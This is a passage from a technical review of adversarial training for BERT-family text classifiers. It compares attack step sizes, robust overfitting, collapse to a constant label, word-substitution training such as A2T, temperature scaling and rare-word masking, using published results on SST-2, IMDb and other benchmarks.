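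In a classifier with one feature, shrinking the coefficient need not reduce accuracy. If the classifier predicts the sign of $\theta x$, it gives the same answers with $\theta = 0.357$ as with $\theta = 0.5$, but with different confidence. With several features, the coefficients shrink unevenly, which can change the answers. For uncorrelated features and a perturbation of length 0.5, the coefficient of a feature with a mean square of 1 shrinks to 80% of its original value, while that of a feature with a mean square of 0.05 shrinks to 17%. Clean accuracy is likely to fall if the smaller feature carries information that the larger one lacks, and may rise if the smaller feature mostly carries noise.

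## Experiments that vary the strength of the attack in training

According to the expansion in the previous section, larger adversarial steps should increase the weight of the robustness penalty relative to the clean loss. Training the same model several times and changing only the step size (a parameter sweep) can show whether larger steps raise robust accuracy and lower clean accuracy.

### Step size and the number of steps

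Zhu, Liu and colleagues trained BERT-base on SST-2, GLUE's collection of film-review sentences, using PGD and FreeLB with step sizes from 0.01 to 0.07. As the step size grew, robust accuracy rose and clean accuracy fell. Models trained with PGD became more robust than those trained with FreeLB but lost much more clean accuracy. Training did not converge at the largest step sizes, though FreeLB converged at larger steps than PGD did.

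Only the step size differs between runs of the same method, so the sweep is good evidence that larger steps cause both changes. But it covers only one backbone, one dataset and one training recipe. Zhu, Liu and colleagues plot the results without giving exact values or naming the attack. The attack can't be TextFooler as they use it in their main experiments, because PGD scores only 12.96% against TextFooler in those experiments and the plot's scale starts near 30%.

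They argue that training fails to converge because the difference between clean and perturbed texts becomes too large for one model to fit both. To support this, they cite a proof that the size of the perturbation limits how far the two distributions can differ. The proof gives only an upper limit, so it doesn't show that a large perturbation always produces a large difference.

The strength of an attack also depends on the number of steps. In a second test, Zhu, Liu and colleagues varied the number of steps but kept its product with the step size at 0.4, from two steps of 0.2 to seven of 0.057. BERT was most robust after training with five steps of 0.08 or six of 0.067. The first-order expansion predicts almost no difference between these settings, because the penalty is the step size times the sum of the gradient lengths. The difference must come from terms the expansion omits or from chance.

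With two large steps, the program computes the gradient only twice and can overshoot the worst point, so the attack is weaker than its length suggests. Zhu, Liu and colleagues suggest that the decline at seven steps comes from robust overfitting, in which a model fits the attacked training texts and does worse on attacked test texts. But seven steps is not many, and other researchers have obtained better results with 30. Variation between runs could also explain the decline.

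### Sweeps that found little or no cost

In *Improving Robustness of Language Models from a Geometry-aware Perspective*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2022) varied the number of attack steps in training on two datasets. They used FreeLB++, which drops FreeLB's projection and takes more steps, so the perturbation can keep growing. The table gives BERT-base's clean accuracy and its robust accuracy under TextFooler, in per cent.

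| Training | SST-2, clean | SST-2, robust | IMDb, clean | IMDb, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 92.4 | 32.8 | 91.2 | 30.7 |
| FreeLB++, 10 steps | 93.3 | 41.9 | 92.1 | 39.5 |
| FreeLB++, 30 steps | 93.4 | 45.6 | 92.3 | 49.8 |
| FreeLB++, 50 steps | 92.0 | 45.5 | 92.3 | 50.2 |

On SST-2, increasing the attack from 30 to 50 steps lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 points and did not improve robustness. On IMDb, a set of full-length film reviews, clean accuracy did not fall. One possible reason is that an IMDb review has about 12 times as many words as an SST-2 sentence, so a perturbation of the same total norm moves each word's embedding only about $1/\sqrt{12}$, or 29%, as far. These experiments did not test this explanation.

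The robust accuracies in this table are not comparable with those from the 2025 experiments. Zhu, Gu and colleagues let TextFooler change at most 15% of the words in SST-2 and 10% in IMDb, and they required the changed text to be very similar to the original. These limits probably explain why plain BERT scores 32.8% on SST-2 here and 8.14% in the later experiments.

They think too many steps hurt because the perturbed examples end up far on the wrong side of the decision boundary. To test this, they trained BERT only on SST-2 sentences that a word-substitution attack had altered until the original model misclassified them. The new model learned these sentences almost perfectly but scored only about 15% on clean test sentences. They then restored the last word the attack had changed in each sentence, which moved the sentence back to the right side of the boundary. A model trained on the restored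 sentences scored about 93%.

An accuracy of 15% is far worse than guessing, so the first model had learned to reverse the usual cues. Similarly, in the artificial data of Tsipras and colleagues, the attack makes the weak features indicate the wrong class. The test is extreme, however, because the first model was trained only on altered sentences and the attack did not adapt as the model changed.

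Weaker attacks can improve results on clean data. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) used one-step PGD at three strengths to fine-tune a BERT-based retriever, a model that finds passages relevant to a query. At medium strength, average ranking quality on clean data rose from 57.0 to 58.1. An attacker who used typos and word swaps to push an irrelevant passage to the top of the results needed 80 edits on average instead of 63, but still succeeded 98.6% of the time.

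The way Tamber and colleagues chose the attack strengths limits what this sweep can show. Medium strength was the setting with the lowest clean loss on held-out data. The low and high settings had to have a clean loss between that of the medium setting and that of the model without adversarial training, which excluded any strength that raised the loss above that model's. The results show that mild adversarial training can help a retriever, but they do not establish how strong the attack must be before the training does harm.

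These sweeps are consistent with clean accuracy rising and then falling as the attack gets stronger. The turning point seems to depend on the dataset and the method, so a developer can't use a sweep on SST-2 to choose the step size for longer texts.

### Learning a weight for each step

Zhu, Liu and colleagues propose to reduce the trade-off by learning how much each step of the attack should count. For each batch, the program first computes the $k$ steps $s_1,\dots,s_k$ of an ordinary PGD attack. It then combines them into one perturbation and computes the loss

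$$L\Big(f_\theta\big(X+\beta\sum_{t=1}^{k}w_t s_t\big),\,y\Big),\qquad w_t\ge 0,\quad \sum_{t=1}^{k}w_t=1.$$

Next, the program changes the step weights $w_t$ to raise this loss and the model's weights $\theta$ to lower it. All texts share the same $k$ step weights, which change throughout training. For PGD, $\beta$ equals $k$, so equal step weights give the ordinary PGD perturbation. With three steps and step weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the program multiplies the steps by 1.5, 0.9 and 0.6 before adding them. The procedure added 1% to 20% to the training time per epoch.

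The step weights shift toward the steps that do the most damage. The balance between clean loss and penalty depends on $\beta$, which Zhu, Liu and colleagues fixed at the value implied by the original method, leaving other values for future work. There is therefore little reason to expect the procedure to recover the clean accuracy that PGD loses.

The published algorithm also starts every step weight at 1 and does nothing to keep the weights' sum at 1. If the sum exceeded 1 in practice, the models trained on larger perturbations than PGD's, which could explain part of the gain in robustness.

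The table gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy under TextFooler, both in per cent. The QNLI task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and the AG News task is to sort news items by topic.

| Backbone and dataset | Plain fine-tuning | PGD | PGD with learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 92.32 / 8.14 | 89.11 / 12.96 | 88.99 / 16.06 |
| BERT, QNLI | 90.60 / 8.80 | 87.00 / 11.30 | 87.90 / 16.80 |
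| BERT, IMDb | 91.21 / 24.48 | 90.43 / 26.31 | 90.56 / 27.12 |
| BERT, AG News | 91.90 / 20.50 | 90.82 / 37.20 | 91.10 / 38.70 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 95.07 / 6.19 | 94.27 / 11.47 | 94.95 / 11.82 |
| DeBERTaV3, SST-2 | 95.99 / 12.60 | 95.18 / 13.99 | 95.76 / 14.50 |

Without an attack, BERT correctly classifies 805 of the 872 SST-2 test sentences after plain fine-tuning, 777 after PGD and 776 after PGD with learned weights (counts calculated from the percentages). Under attack, it correctly classifies 71, 113 and 140. The learned weights keep PGD's clean accuracy and add robustness, but do not restore the clean accuracy of plain fine-tuning. Zhu, Liu and colleagues say their method improves robustness without sacrificing clean accuracy, but for BERT on SST-2 this is true only in comparison with PGD.

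Using a milder attack method in training recovers more clean accuracy. On SST-2, FreeLB with learned weights reached 91.63% clean accuracy and 15.69% robust accuracy. It was almost as robust as PGD with learned weights, and its clean accuracy was 2.6 points higher. TA-VAT, which adjusts the perturbation for each token, reached 91.51% clean accuracy and 18.46% robust accuracy with learned weights, better than PGD on both measures.

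On QNLI, the learned weights improved PGD's clean accuracy by 0.9 points and its robust accuracy under TextFooler by 5.5 points, but its clean accuracy was still 2.7 points below that of plain fine-tuning. Robust accuracy under BAE fell from 43.6% to 41.2%. Three figures in the TA-VAT rows for QNLI are identical to figures for SST-2. This looks like a copying error, so those rows are best ignored.

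On the other two datasets, learned weights raised robust accuracy only slightly or lowered it. Under TextFooler, they lowered FreeLB's robust accuracy by 0.68 points on IMDb and 0.23 on AG News, and TA-VAT's by 1.70 and 2.44. Zhu, Liu and colleagues suggest that longer texts are harder to defend because attacks may replace a fixed share of the words, which amounts to more words in a longer text. This could explain the result on IMDb but not the one on AG News, whose texts are about as long as QNLI's (an average of 40 words, compared with 37).

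The pattern was different for the newer backbones, RoBERTa and DeBERTaV3. PGD lowered their clean accuracy by only 0.8 points, and the learned weights recovered most of that. But the weights improved robust accuracy under TextFooler by only 0.35 and 0.51 points respectively, or three and four sentences. DeBERTaV3's gain on AdvGLUE was much larger, from 57.14% to 67.34%. PGD raised DeBERTaV3's robust accuracy under TextFooler here but lowered it in Wang and Lin's benchmark, so the effect of PGD varies with the details of the experiment even for a single backbone and a single kind of text.

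### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training can also overfit to the attacked training texts. Zhu and Rao (2023), in *Exploring Robust Overfitting for Pre-trained Language Models*, trained BERT-base on SST-2 for 100 epochs (passes over the training set) with FreeLB, TA-VAT and InfoBERT, which adds losses from information theory to adversarial training. In all three methods, the attack took ten steps of size 0.01. The loss on attacked training sentences fell to nearly zero within a few epochs, but the loss on attacked test sentences rose from the start.

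This is robust overfitting, which is easy to distinguish from failure to converge by the training loss. A model that fails to converge has a high loss even on its training data, whereas an overfitted model has a very low loss on attacked training data and does badly only on new examples. In image classifiers, robust overfitting typically begins after a drop in the learning rate, but the encoders overfitted much earlier.

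Test loss can rise without the model making more mistakes. In a two-class task, a model that gives the correct label a probability of 40% is wrong, and its loss is $-\ln 0.4=0.92$. If the probability falls to 1%, the model is still wrong, but the loss is 4.6. Part of the increase may therefore come from growing confidence in answers that were already wrong.

Zhu and Rao attribute the overfitting to memorisation. When they attacked the training sentences again from new random starting points, the models trained with FreeLB and TA-VAT still classified nearly all of them correctly. But accuracy on the same sentences fell sharply when the attack ran for more than the ten steps used in training. The models had thus adapted to one strength of attack as well as to particular sentences.

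The usual remedies did little. Dropout rates of 0.1 to 0.4 did not stop the test loss from rising. Rates of 0.7 to 0.9 did, but robust accuracy was then low. Weight decay, which penalises large model weights, also failed to prevent overfitting. The most effective remedy was flooding, which replaces the training loss $L$ with

$$|L-b|+b.$$

Flooding changes the training loss only when it falls below the flooding level $b$, and then training pushes it back up. With $b=0.1$, for example, a loss of 0.04 becomes 0.16, and the optimiser can reduce this only by letting the original loss rise toward 0.1. The model therefore never fits the attacked training texts perfectly. With flooding, the loss on attacked test sentences stayed low instead of rising as it had before.

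The results against attacks that substitute words were mixed. On SST-2, flooding raised FreeLB's robust accuracy under TextFooler from 8.94% to 11.93% and its clean accuracy from 92.32% to 92.66%. It raised TA-VAT's clean accuracy from 92.66% to 93.58% but lowered its robust accuracy from 14.56% to 11.24%. Each figure comes from a single run. Preventing overfitting to embedding-space attacks does not guarantee better protection against word substitutions.

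Robust overfitting also makes sweeps harder to interpret. Zhu, Liu and colleagues trained their models for ten epochs by default. If some step sizes lead to overfitting sooner than others, a comparison after the last epoch mixes the effect of the attack's strength with the effect of training too long.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, show that accuracy under attack can change sharply from one epoch to the next. They trained BERT to detect toxic comments in the Jigsaw dataset, using one-step perturbations of the embeddings. The model classified 42.74% of attacked comments correctly after three epochs, but only 10.93% after four. Over the same epoch, the training loss fell from 0.104 to 0.092, and clean accuracy barely changed, from 94.96% to 94.63%. RoBERTa's accuracy on attacked comments fell from 69.01% to 12.40% between the first and second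 epochs. On ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, BERT's accuracy under attack stayed between 31% and 35%, and RoBERTa's mostly improved.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga attribute the sudden drop to a single attention head, a small component of the network that the Jigsaw classifiers depend on heavily. The make-up of the test data suggests another possible cause. Only 583 of the 7,400 Jigsaw comments they attacked were toxic, and the attack on BERT succeeded on 5,026. At least 88% of the successful attacks therefore made a non-toxic comment look toxic. A model can do well on such examples by answering "non-toxic" more often, so the drop may partly reflect a change in how readily the model calls a comment toxic. Clean accuracy would hardly reveal such a change, because a model that always answered "non-toxic" would score 92.1%.

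### Collapse to a constant answer

In the most extreme failure, the model gives every text the same label. In *Where to Defend?*, Slim, Tajeddine and colleagues (2026) observed this in DeepSC, a small transformer system for sending text over a noisy radio channel. Its encoder turns each token into a vector of 128 numbers, and another network, the channel encoder, compresses the vector to 16 numbers for transmission. To test classification, they replaced the part that reconstructs the text with a two-class sentiment classifier and trained the system on SST-2 and Yelp reviews.

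They compared four defences, all based on PGD, which differed in where they applied the perturbation during training:

- the token embeddings, after the network adds position information
- the output of the encoder's three transformer layers
- the compressed output of the channel encoder
- both the embeddings and the encoder output

Only the defence at the channel encoder produced a working classifier. The other three collapsed on both datasets, with clean accuracies between 49.0% and 50.0%. The larger class makes up 51.0% of the SST-2 test set, so a model that always chose the smaller class would score 49.0%.

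Accuracy near 50% could also come from random answers, so Slim and colleagues examined the encoder's output as well. They averaged each text's token vectors and computed the Fisher ratio

$$F=\frac{\|\mu_+-\mu_-\|^2}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_++\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_-}.$$

The ratio is the squared distance between the average positive text and the average negative text, divided by the total variance within the two classes. It was between 1.6 and 3.4 for the working classifiers and below 0.001 for the collapsed ones. In the collapsed classifiers, the encoder had thus stopped separating positive from negative texts, which a fault in the final classifier alone would not explain.

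A simple calculation shows why a constant answer can be attractive. The training loss gave equal weight to clean and attacked texts. Suppose the model gives the correct label a probability $q$ on a clean text, and the attack is strong enough to reduce this to $1-q$. The loss is then

$$-\tfrac12\ln q-\tfrac12\ln(1-q),$$

which is smallest at $q=0.5$, where it equals 0.69. A confident model with $q=0.9$ has a loss of 1.20. If the attack can always reverse the answer, the model does best by ignoring the text.

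The perturbations were indeed large. Each could change every number in the attacked vectors by up to 0.3, and the step size of 1 pushed almost every number to that limit in a single step. The perturbation of one token's embedding could therefore have a length of up to $0.3\times\sqrt{128}=3.4$, while the BERT experiments at a fixed total limited the perturbation of a whole sentence to about 0.4. The comparison is rough because the embeddings of the two models may differ in scale.

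Training against attacks on the encoder output caused collapse, even though these attacks hardly affected the accuracy of a fully trained classifier, so the size of the perturbation does not fully explain the collapse. Early in training, the vectors of the two classes are probably so close together that even these attacks can reverse the answer. Starting from a pretrained backbone or increasing the strength of the attack gradually might therefore reduce the risk.

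The defence that avoided collapse did worse than the undefended model under attacks on the embeddings, by 5 to 11 points on SST-2 and about 31 points on Yelp. It may have avoided collapse because the attack used in training was too weak to disrupt the training.

None of the defences collapsed when the system's task was to reconstruct the text. Training against attacks on the encoder output raised BLEU, a measure of word overlap with the original from 0 to 1, from about 0.10 to 0.64 under the same attack, but lowered it by 0.26 on unattacked text. Slim and colleagues conjecture, but have not yet tested, that classifiers would also avoid collapse with at least four classes or with a limit of 0.1 instead of 0.3. The first idea is plausible because a constant answer has a higher loss when there are more classes. With four equally common classes, its loss is at least $\ln 4=1.39$, twice the minimum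 for two.

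## Comparisons of adversarial training methods

Besides attack strength, a developer must choose whether to alter words or embeddings, and whether to use an attack at all, since ordinary data augmentation or a change to the loss can also improve robustness. Two studies tested many of these options, each using a single protocol. Altinisik and colleagues compared seven methods on BERT, and Wang and Lin compared eight on four backbones.

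### A2T, a faster attack for training

Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, designed a cheaper alternative to TextFooler for use in training, called A2T (short for "Attacking to Training"). TextFooler needs one pass through the model for each word it ranks. A2T runs the model forward and backward once and gives each word the score

$$I(x_i)=\|\nabla_{e_i}L(\theta,x,y)\|_1,$$

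the sum of the absolute values of the loss gradient for that word's embedding $e_i$. A high score means that a small change to the word would change the loss a lot.

A2T tries up to 20 near-synonyms for each word, starting with the highest-scoring one. It takes them from word vectors that place synonyms close together. The replacement must have the same part of speech, and A2T uses a small encoder to reject texts whose meaning seems to have changed too much. Yoo and Qi also limit the attack to changing 10% of the words and, during training, to 200 model queries per text. On 1,000 IMDb reviews, A2T took about 6 seconds per review, compared with 17 for TextFooler.

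Training consists of one ordinary epoch followed by three adversarial ones. Before each adversarial epoch, the program attacks training texts in random order until it has enough altered texts to equal 20% of the training set. The model then trains on the original and altered texts together, with equal weight on the two losses. Unlike PGD's perturbations, the altered texts stay the same for a whole epoch while the model changes. In a test on IMDb that varied the number of altered texts up to 100% of the training set, BERT was most robust at 20%.

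Yoo and Qi found that A2T usually raised clean accuracy. BERT improved from 93.97% to 94.49% on IMDb and from 85.40% to 85.61% on MR, a set of short film reviews. It classified about 130 more of the 25,000 IMDb test reviews correctly, but only two more of the 1,000 MR test reviews. On SNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, clean accuracy fell by 0.13 percentage points for BERT and 0.40 for RoBERTa.

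Robustness to other attacks improved on some datasets but not all. TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 66.0% on IMDb and from 91.6% to 90.6% on MR, but rose from 55.9% to 57.9% on Yelp reviews.

### Words, embeddings and back-translation on BERT

Altinisik and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MR and IMDb for four epochs with each of these methods:

- **Word substitution:** A2T, BERT-Attack and A2T-MLM. The last two take replacement words from BERT's masked language modelling.
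- **Embedding-space perturbation:** PGD, and a consistency loss whose perturbations try to change the model's own prediction.
- **Augmentation without an attack:** back-translation, which translates a text into another language and back, and SSMBA, which masks some words and has a language model fill the gaps.

The table gives clean accuracy and the average success rate of four word-substitution attacks (TextFooler, BAE, A2T and PSO), both in per cent. Training time is relative to plain fine-tuning.

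| Training | Clean, MR | Clean, IMDb | Attack success, MR | Attack success, IMDb | Time, IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 85.27 | 93.49 | 62.0 | 63.8 | 1 |
| A2T | 83.58 | 92.59 | 56.1 | 59.5 | 20.3 |
| A2T-MLM | 83.90 | 92.70 | 57.2 | 49.2 | 18.9 |
| BERT-Attack | 84.61 | 92.63 | 56.1 | 52.6 | 18.9 |
| SSMBA | 85.24 | 93.49 | 60.3 | 61.0 | 1.4 |
| Back-translation | 84.96 | 93.44 | 56.5 | 41.6 | 2.7 |
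| PGD | 86.59 | 93.80 | 60.5 | 66.2 | 2.0 |
| Consistency loss | 86.49 | 93.24 | 61.5 | 71.4 | 2.1 |

PGD had the highest clean accuracy on both datasets, but it made BERT only slightly harder to attack on MR and easier to attack on IMDb. Word substitution made the model more robust but lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 to 1.7 points, and training took 19 to 20 times as long on IMDb.

The effect of training differs widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. On MR, PGD training lowered A2T's success rate from 33.8% to 20.9%, while training on A2T lowered it only to 27.6%. But PGD training raised TextFooler's success rate from 82.1% to 87.8%. This may be because A2T can change only a few words and must use close synonyms, so its changes resemble the small perturbations in PGD training more than TextFooler's do.

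Altinisik and colleagues define the success rate as the number of successful attacks divided by the number of samples. The denominator can't be all samples, because TextFooler's 87.8% success rate against the PGD model on MR is higher than that model's clean accuracy of 86.59%. If the rate covers only correctly classified texts, robust accuracy under TextFooler on MR is about 15% for plain BERT, 11% for PGD and 18% for A2T. On IMDb, it is about 18% for plain BERT, 5% for PGD and 51% for back-translation.

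Back-translation had the best result on IMDb, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Altinisik and colleagues attribute this to the length of the reviews, which lets the translator produce more varied versions. Back-translation also needs to run only once, before training starts.

Other experiments found smaller benefits from augmentation. When Yoo and Qi trained BERT on IMDb with back-translated reviews, A2T's attack success rate fell from 42.9% to 33.1%, while training with A2T lowered it to 12.7%. Tamber and colleagues found that training on paraphrases, a similar kind of augmentation, only weakly improved the robustness of models that score texts.

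Training against one kind of attack may not protect against another. PGD and training on gradient-guided word swaps did not reliably help against content injection, in which an attacker inserts misleading material into a passage. Training on injected content helped most against injection but usually gave less protection against word swaps and typos.

PGD's gain in clean accuracy on MR is about 14 test reviews, and Altinisik and colleagues do not report how much results vary between runs. To look for a cause of the gain, they fine-tuned BERT to label parts of speech and listed the words that most strongly activated the neurons linked to each label. In the eight categories they show, 33 of 71 words matched the label's part of speech after plain fine-tuning, compared with 48 of 73 after PGD. They conclude that PGD produces more specialised neurons.

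This is weak evidence for an effect on sentiment classification. There are few words, and the count for past-tense verbs fell from five of five to none of five. A labeller using only the ten highest-ranked neurons scored 35.3% after PGD, barely above the 34.2% after plain fine-tuning.

### Substitutions that change the label

Yoo and Qi found that A2T raised BERT's clean accuracy on IMDb by 0.52 points, but Altinisik and colleagues found that A2T lowered it by 0.90. With 25,000 test reviews, this gap is too large to come from the choice of test examples. A difference in the number of altered texts is also unlikely to explain it. Altinisik and colleagues used the published settings, and their extra training time was enough to attack about 15,000 reviews at 6 seconds each, roughly the number needed to attack 20% of the training set in each epoch. Differences between training runs or in details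 of the set-up could explain the gap.

Altinisik and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to label noise: altered reviews that no longer match their original labels. Suppose "bad" appears in 100 negative training reviews and 5 positive ones, so 95% of the reviews that contain it are negative. If an attack changes "good" to "bad" in 20 positive reviews, the share falls to 80%, and the model learns to rely less on "bad", even though it is a useful word. The attack worsens the problem by targeting the words that most affect the prediction.

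Yoo and Qi's comparison of A2T with A2T-MLM supports this explanation. The two attacks rank words in the same way and have nearly the same constraints, but A2T-MLM's replacement words are chosen to fit the context and may change the meaning. Training with A2T-MLM lowered clean accuracy in all eight combinations of backbone and dataset, with the largest drop, 3.0 points, for RoBERTa on SNLI. Training with A2T raised clean accuracy in six of the eight.

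The results of Altinisik and colleagues fit the label-noise explanation less well. A2T lowered clean accuracy slightly more than A2T-MLM on both datasets, even though A2T's synonyms should change fewer labels. Label noise probably contributes to the loss of clean accuracy in word-level training, but it doesn't explain all the differences between methods.

### Perturbing a later layer

*Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2024) suggests why perturbing the embeddings improves clean accuracy more than robustness. The vectors that real texts produce in a given layer tend to lie near a manifold, a surface with fewer dimensions than the layer. According to earlier work it cites, training on perturbed examples near this manifold helps clean accuracy, while training on examples far from it helps robustness.

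One way to measure how far a perturbed example lies from the surface formed by the vectors of real texts is to find the main directions in which those vectors vary and calculate how much of the example those directions leave unexplained. By this measure, perturbed examples in BERT and RoBERTa were closer to the surface at the embeddings than in later layers. The pattern was reversed in image models, which would fit their larger gains in robustness and their loss of clean accuracy.

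SMAAT perturbs the last layer of BERT or RoBERTa. It improved BERT's robustness by 8.6% on AG News, 15.7% on IMDb and 28.8% on Yelp, with clean accuracy close to that of ordinary training. It needed 25% to 33% of the GPU time of standard adversarial training, because the attack doesn't have to send gradients back through the whole network.

These gains support the choice of layer but do not prove the explanation, because the last layer differs from the embeddings in other ways too. Perturbing a late layer can fail, as it did in the collapsed DeepSC classifiers, although that system did not start from a pretrained backbone.

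### Eight defences on four backbones

Wang and Lin tested BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTaV3 and BGE-M3, a larger encoder built for retrieval. They included PGD, FreeLB, TA-VAT and a form of flooding, as well as methods that only make the model's predictions less extreme. Label smoothing, for instance, trains the model to give the correct class a probability of 90% instead of 100%. Adversarial label smoothing gives the remaining probability to the class the model considers least likely.

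Temperature-based training, or TTSO, divides the model's scores $z_i$ by a temperature $T$ before turning them into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

If two classes have scores of 4 and 0, the first has a probability of 98% at a temperature of $T=1$ but 60% at $T=10$, the value Wang and Lin used. Their own variant, TTSO++, sets $T=10+0.5H(p)$, where the entropy $H(p)$ measures how uncertain the prediction is.

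The table's SST-2 columns give clean accuracy and then robust accuracy under TextFooler, in per cent. The next two columns give the average change from plain fine-tuning, in percentage points, across all four backbones and four datasets (calculated from the published results). The datasets are SST-2, MR, MRPC (paraphrase detection) and SciTail (inference about science questions). The last column gives RoBERTa's training time on SST-2 relative to plain fine-tuning.

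| Training | BERT, SST-2 | DeBERTaV3, SST-2 | Average change, clean | Average change, robust | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 91.54 / 6.59 | 95.22 / 8.57 | – | – | 1 |
| PGD | 92.64 / 8.73 | 94.67 / 8.73 | −0.1 | +1.4 | 6.3 |
| FreeLB | 91.98 / 8.57 | 95.22 / 10.32 | +0.4 | +1.7 | 2.6 |
| TA-VAT | 92.64 / 10.71 | 95.83 / 11.04 | +0.6 | +3.0 | 4.2 |
| Flooding | 89.84 / 11.64 | 95.22 / 7.36 | −0.3 | +0.7 | 1.2 |
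| Label smoothing | 91.76 / 12.25 | 95.22 / 22.24 | +0.1 | +5.8 | 1.1 |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 91.21 / 15.54 | 95.55 / 15.76 | −0.2 | +6.2 | 1.2 |
| TTSO | 91.71 / 41.63 | 95.66 / 55.02 | −0.1 | +31.2 | 1.1 |
| TTSO++ | 91.76 / 43.27 | 95.55 / 56.07 | −0.1 | +32.9 | 1.1 |

PGD's effect depended on the backbone. For BERT, it raised robust accuracy on all four datasets, by an average of 6.1 points, and clean accuracy on three. For the other three backbones, it lowered robust accuracy by an average of 0.2 points. It also lowered DeBERTaV3's clean accuracy on every dataset.

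FreeLB was better for clean accuracy than PGD, as expected from its smaller penalty. It raised clean accuracy in 13 of the 16 combinations of backbone and dataset, while PGD raised it in 7. TA-VAT also raised it in 13 and had the largest average gain in robustness of the three embedding-space methods.

PGD was also the slowest method. It took 10.2 times as long as plain fine-tuning on MRPC and 4.1 times as long on SIQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about social situations. FreeLB took 2.2 to 3.1 times as long as plain fine-tuning on the three datasets Wang and Lin timed. Smoothing and temperature scaling added at most 20% to training time, because they require no inner maximisation.

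Temperature-based training had by far the highest robust accuracy, but whether the gain is real depends on how well the attack works on such models (see the section on measurement). The gain varied by task. TTSO++ raised robust accuracy by 34 to 48 points on SST-2, MR and MRPC but by only 9 to 11 on SciTail. On SIQA, it raised RoBERTa's robust accuracy from 57.98% to 63.01%, compared with 62.33% for TA-VAT.

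TTSO++ scored higher than TTSO in all 16 combinations, which is surprising because the two methods are almost the same. With two classes, the entropy is at most 0.69 (using natural logarithms), so the temperature only ranges from 10 to 10.35. Wang and Lin also first say that uncertain predictions should get a lower temperature, but their formula gives those predictions a higher one.

### Why PGD raises accuracy in some studies and lowers it in others

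Wang and Lin found that PGD raised BERT's clean accuracy on SST-2 by 1.1 points, but Zhu, Liu and colleagues found a drop of 3.2 points. Altinisik and colleagues found a gain of 1.3 points on MR. Several differences between the experiments could explain these results, but no experiment isolates the cause.

One difference between the studies is the size of the perturbation. Altinisik and colleagues limited its length to 0.003. Wang and Lin's PGD takes five steps of 0.03 from a random start of length 0.05, so its perturbation can reach a length of 0.2. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) follows FreeLB's original settings, with limits from 0.15 to 0.6. If the gradient has length 0.5, then to first order a perturbation of length 0.003 adds at most 0.0015 to the loss, while one of length 0.2 adds up to 0.1. At 0.003, the adversarial loss is almost equal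 to the clean loss, which could explain why PGD did not lower clean accuracy in Altinisik and colleagues' experiments.

It is unclear whether the figure of 0.003 limits the perturbation's length or each number in it. Altinisik and colleagues call it a limit on length, but they also describe an algorithm that clips the perturbation to within $\pm\epsilon$. If the limit applied to each number separately, the perturbation of a 20-token sentence, which has 15,360 numbers in BERT-base, could reach a length of 0.37, which would be a normal size. This would also help explain how PGD training raised TextFooler's success rate on IMDb from 80.6% to 94.7%, a large change for a perturbation of length 0.003 to cause.

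Larger perturbations do not always lower clean accuracy. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021) compared defences under one protocol and found that FreeLB++, which allows larger perturbations than FreeLB, was the most robust. FreeLB++ also raised clean accuracy on AG News by 0.6%.

The amount of training data may matter more for the two results on SST-2. Wang and Lin used a version with 6,920 training sentences, while Zhu, Liu and colleagues used the GLUE version, which has about 67,000 examples. Adversarial training may help clean accuracy more when data are scarce, as Tsipras and colleagues found with images.

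The two studies also trained for different lengths of time, four epochs and ten, and it isn't obvious how this affects clean accuracy. *It's Morphin' Time! Combating Linguistic Discrimination with Inflectional Perturbations* (2020) tested question-answering and translation models on texts with altered word endings. After one epoch of adversarial fine-tuning, the question-answering model had lost almost 2 points on clean data. After four epochs it had recovered nearly all of them, though it did slightly worse on answerable questions. The translation model also recovered some of its clean performance with longer training but became less robust to new attacks. The same method can therefore appear to reduce clean performance noticeably or hardly at all, depending on when training stops.

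Model selection can also hide a loss of clean accuracy. Wang and Lin tried three learning rates and kept the model with the highest accuracy on clean validation data. This favours learning rates that preserve clean accuracy, even if another would make the model more robust.

Finally, a perturbation of the same length may be large for one backbone and small for another. Wang and Lin used the same PGD settings for every backbone without adjusting for the scale of its embeddings. This might be why DeBERTaV3 lost accuracy where BERT gained it, but they did not test this. Differences between tasks further complicate the comparison, and they also appear with CreAT, which a later section covers.

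### Masking suspicious words

*Defensive Dual Masking for Robust Adversarial Defense* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, DDM, that trains without the inner maximisation. During training, DDM inserts mask symbols at the start of each text, one for every five tokens. At test time, it replaces the 20% of the text's tokens that are rarest in the training data with mask symbols, then classifies the result. It masks rare tokens because attacks often replace common words with rarer ones.

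DDM therefore masks four tokens in a 20-token review, whether or not the review was attacked. Clean accuracy hardly changed despite this masking. The table gives BERT's clean accuracy and then its accuracy under TextFooler, in per cent, averaged over five runs. MI4D is an earlier method from the same group that inserts mask symbols at random in both training and testing.

| Dataset | Plain fine-tuning | MI4D | DDM |
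|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.6 / 4.6 | 92.0 / 44.1 | 91.9 / 63.3 |
| AG News | 92.8 / 19.1 | 93.0 / 67.3 | 92.8 / 82.3 |
| IMDb | 91.4 / 10.3 | 91.8 / 56.6 | 91.9 / 76.3 |
| MR | 85.7 / 6.5 | 85.8 / 45.7 | 86.0 / 55.2 |

Both parts of the method improve robustness. On SST-2, masking rare words only at test time raised accuracy under TextFooler from 4.6% to 41.7%, and inserting masks only during training raised it to 30.4%. The filter found only 69% of the words that TextFooler had changed.

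DDM added 11% to 14% to the training time, much less than PGD did. However, classification, including the search for suspicious words, took 1.4 to 1.9 times as long as with plain BERT, which matters for a filter that has to process every comment on a website.

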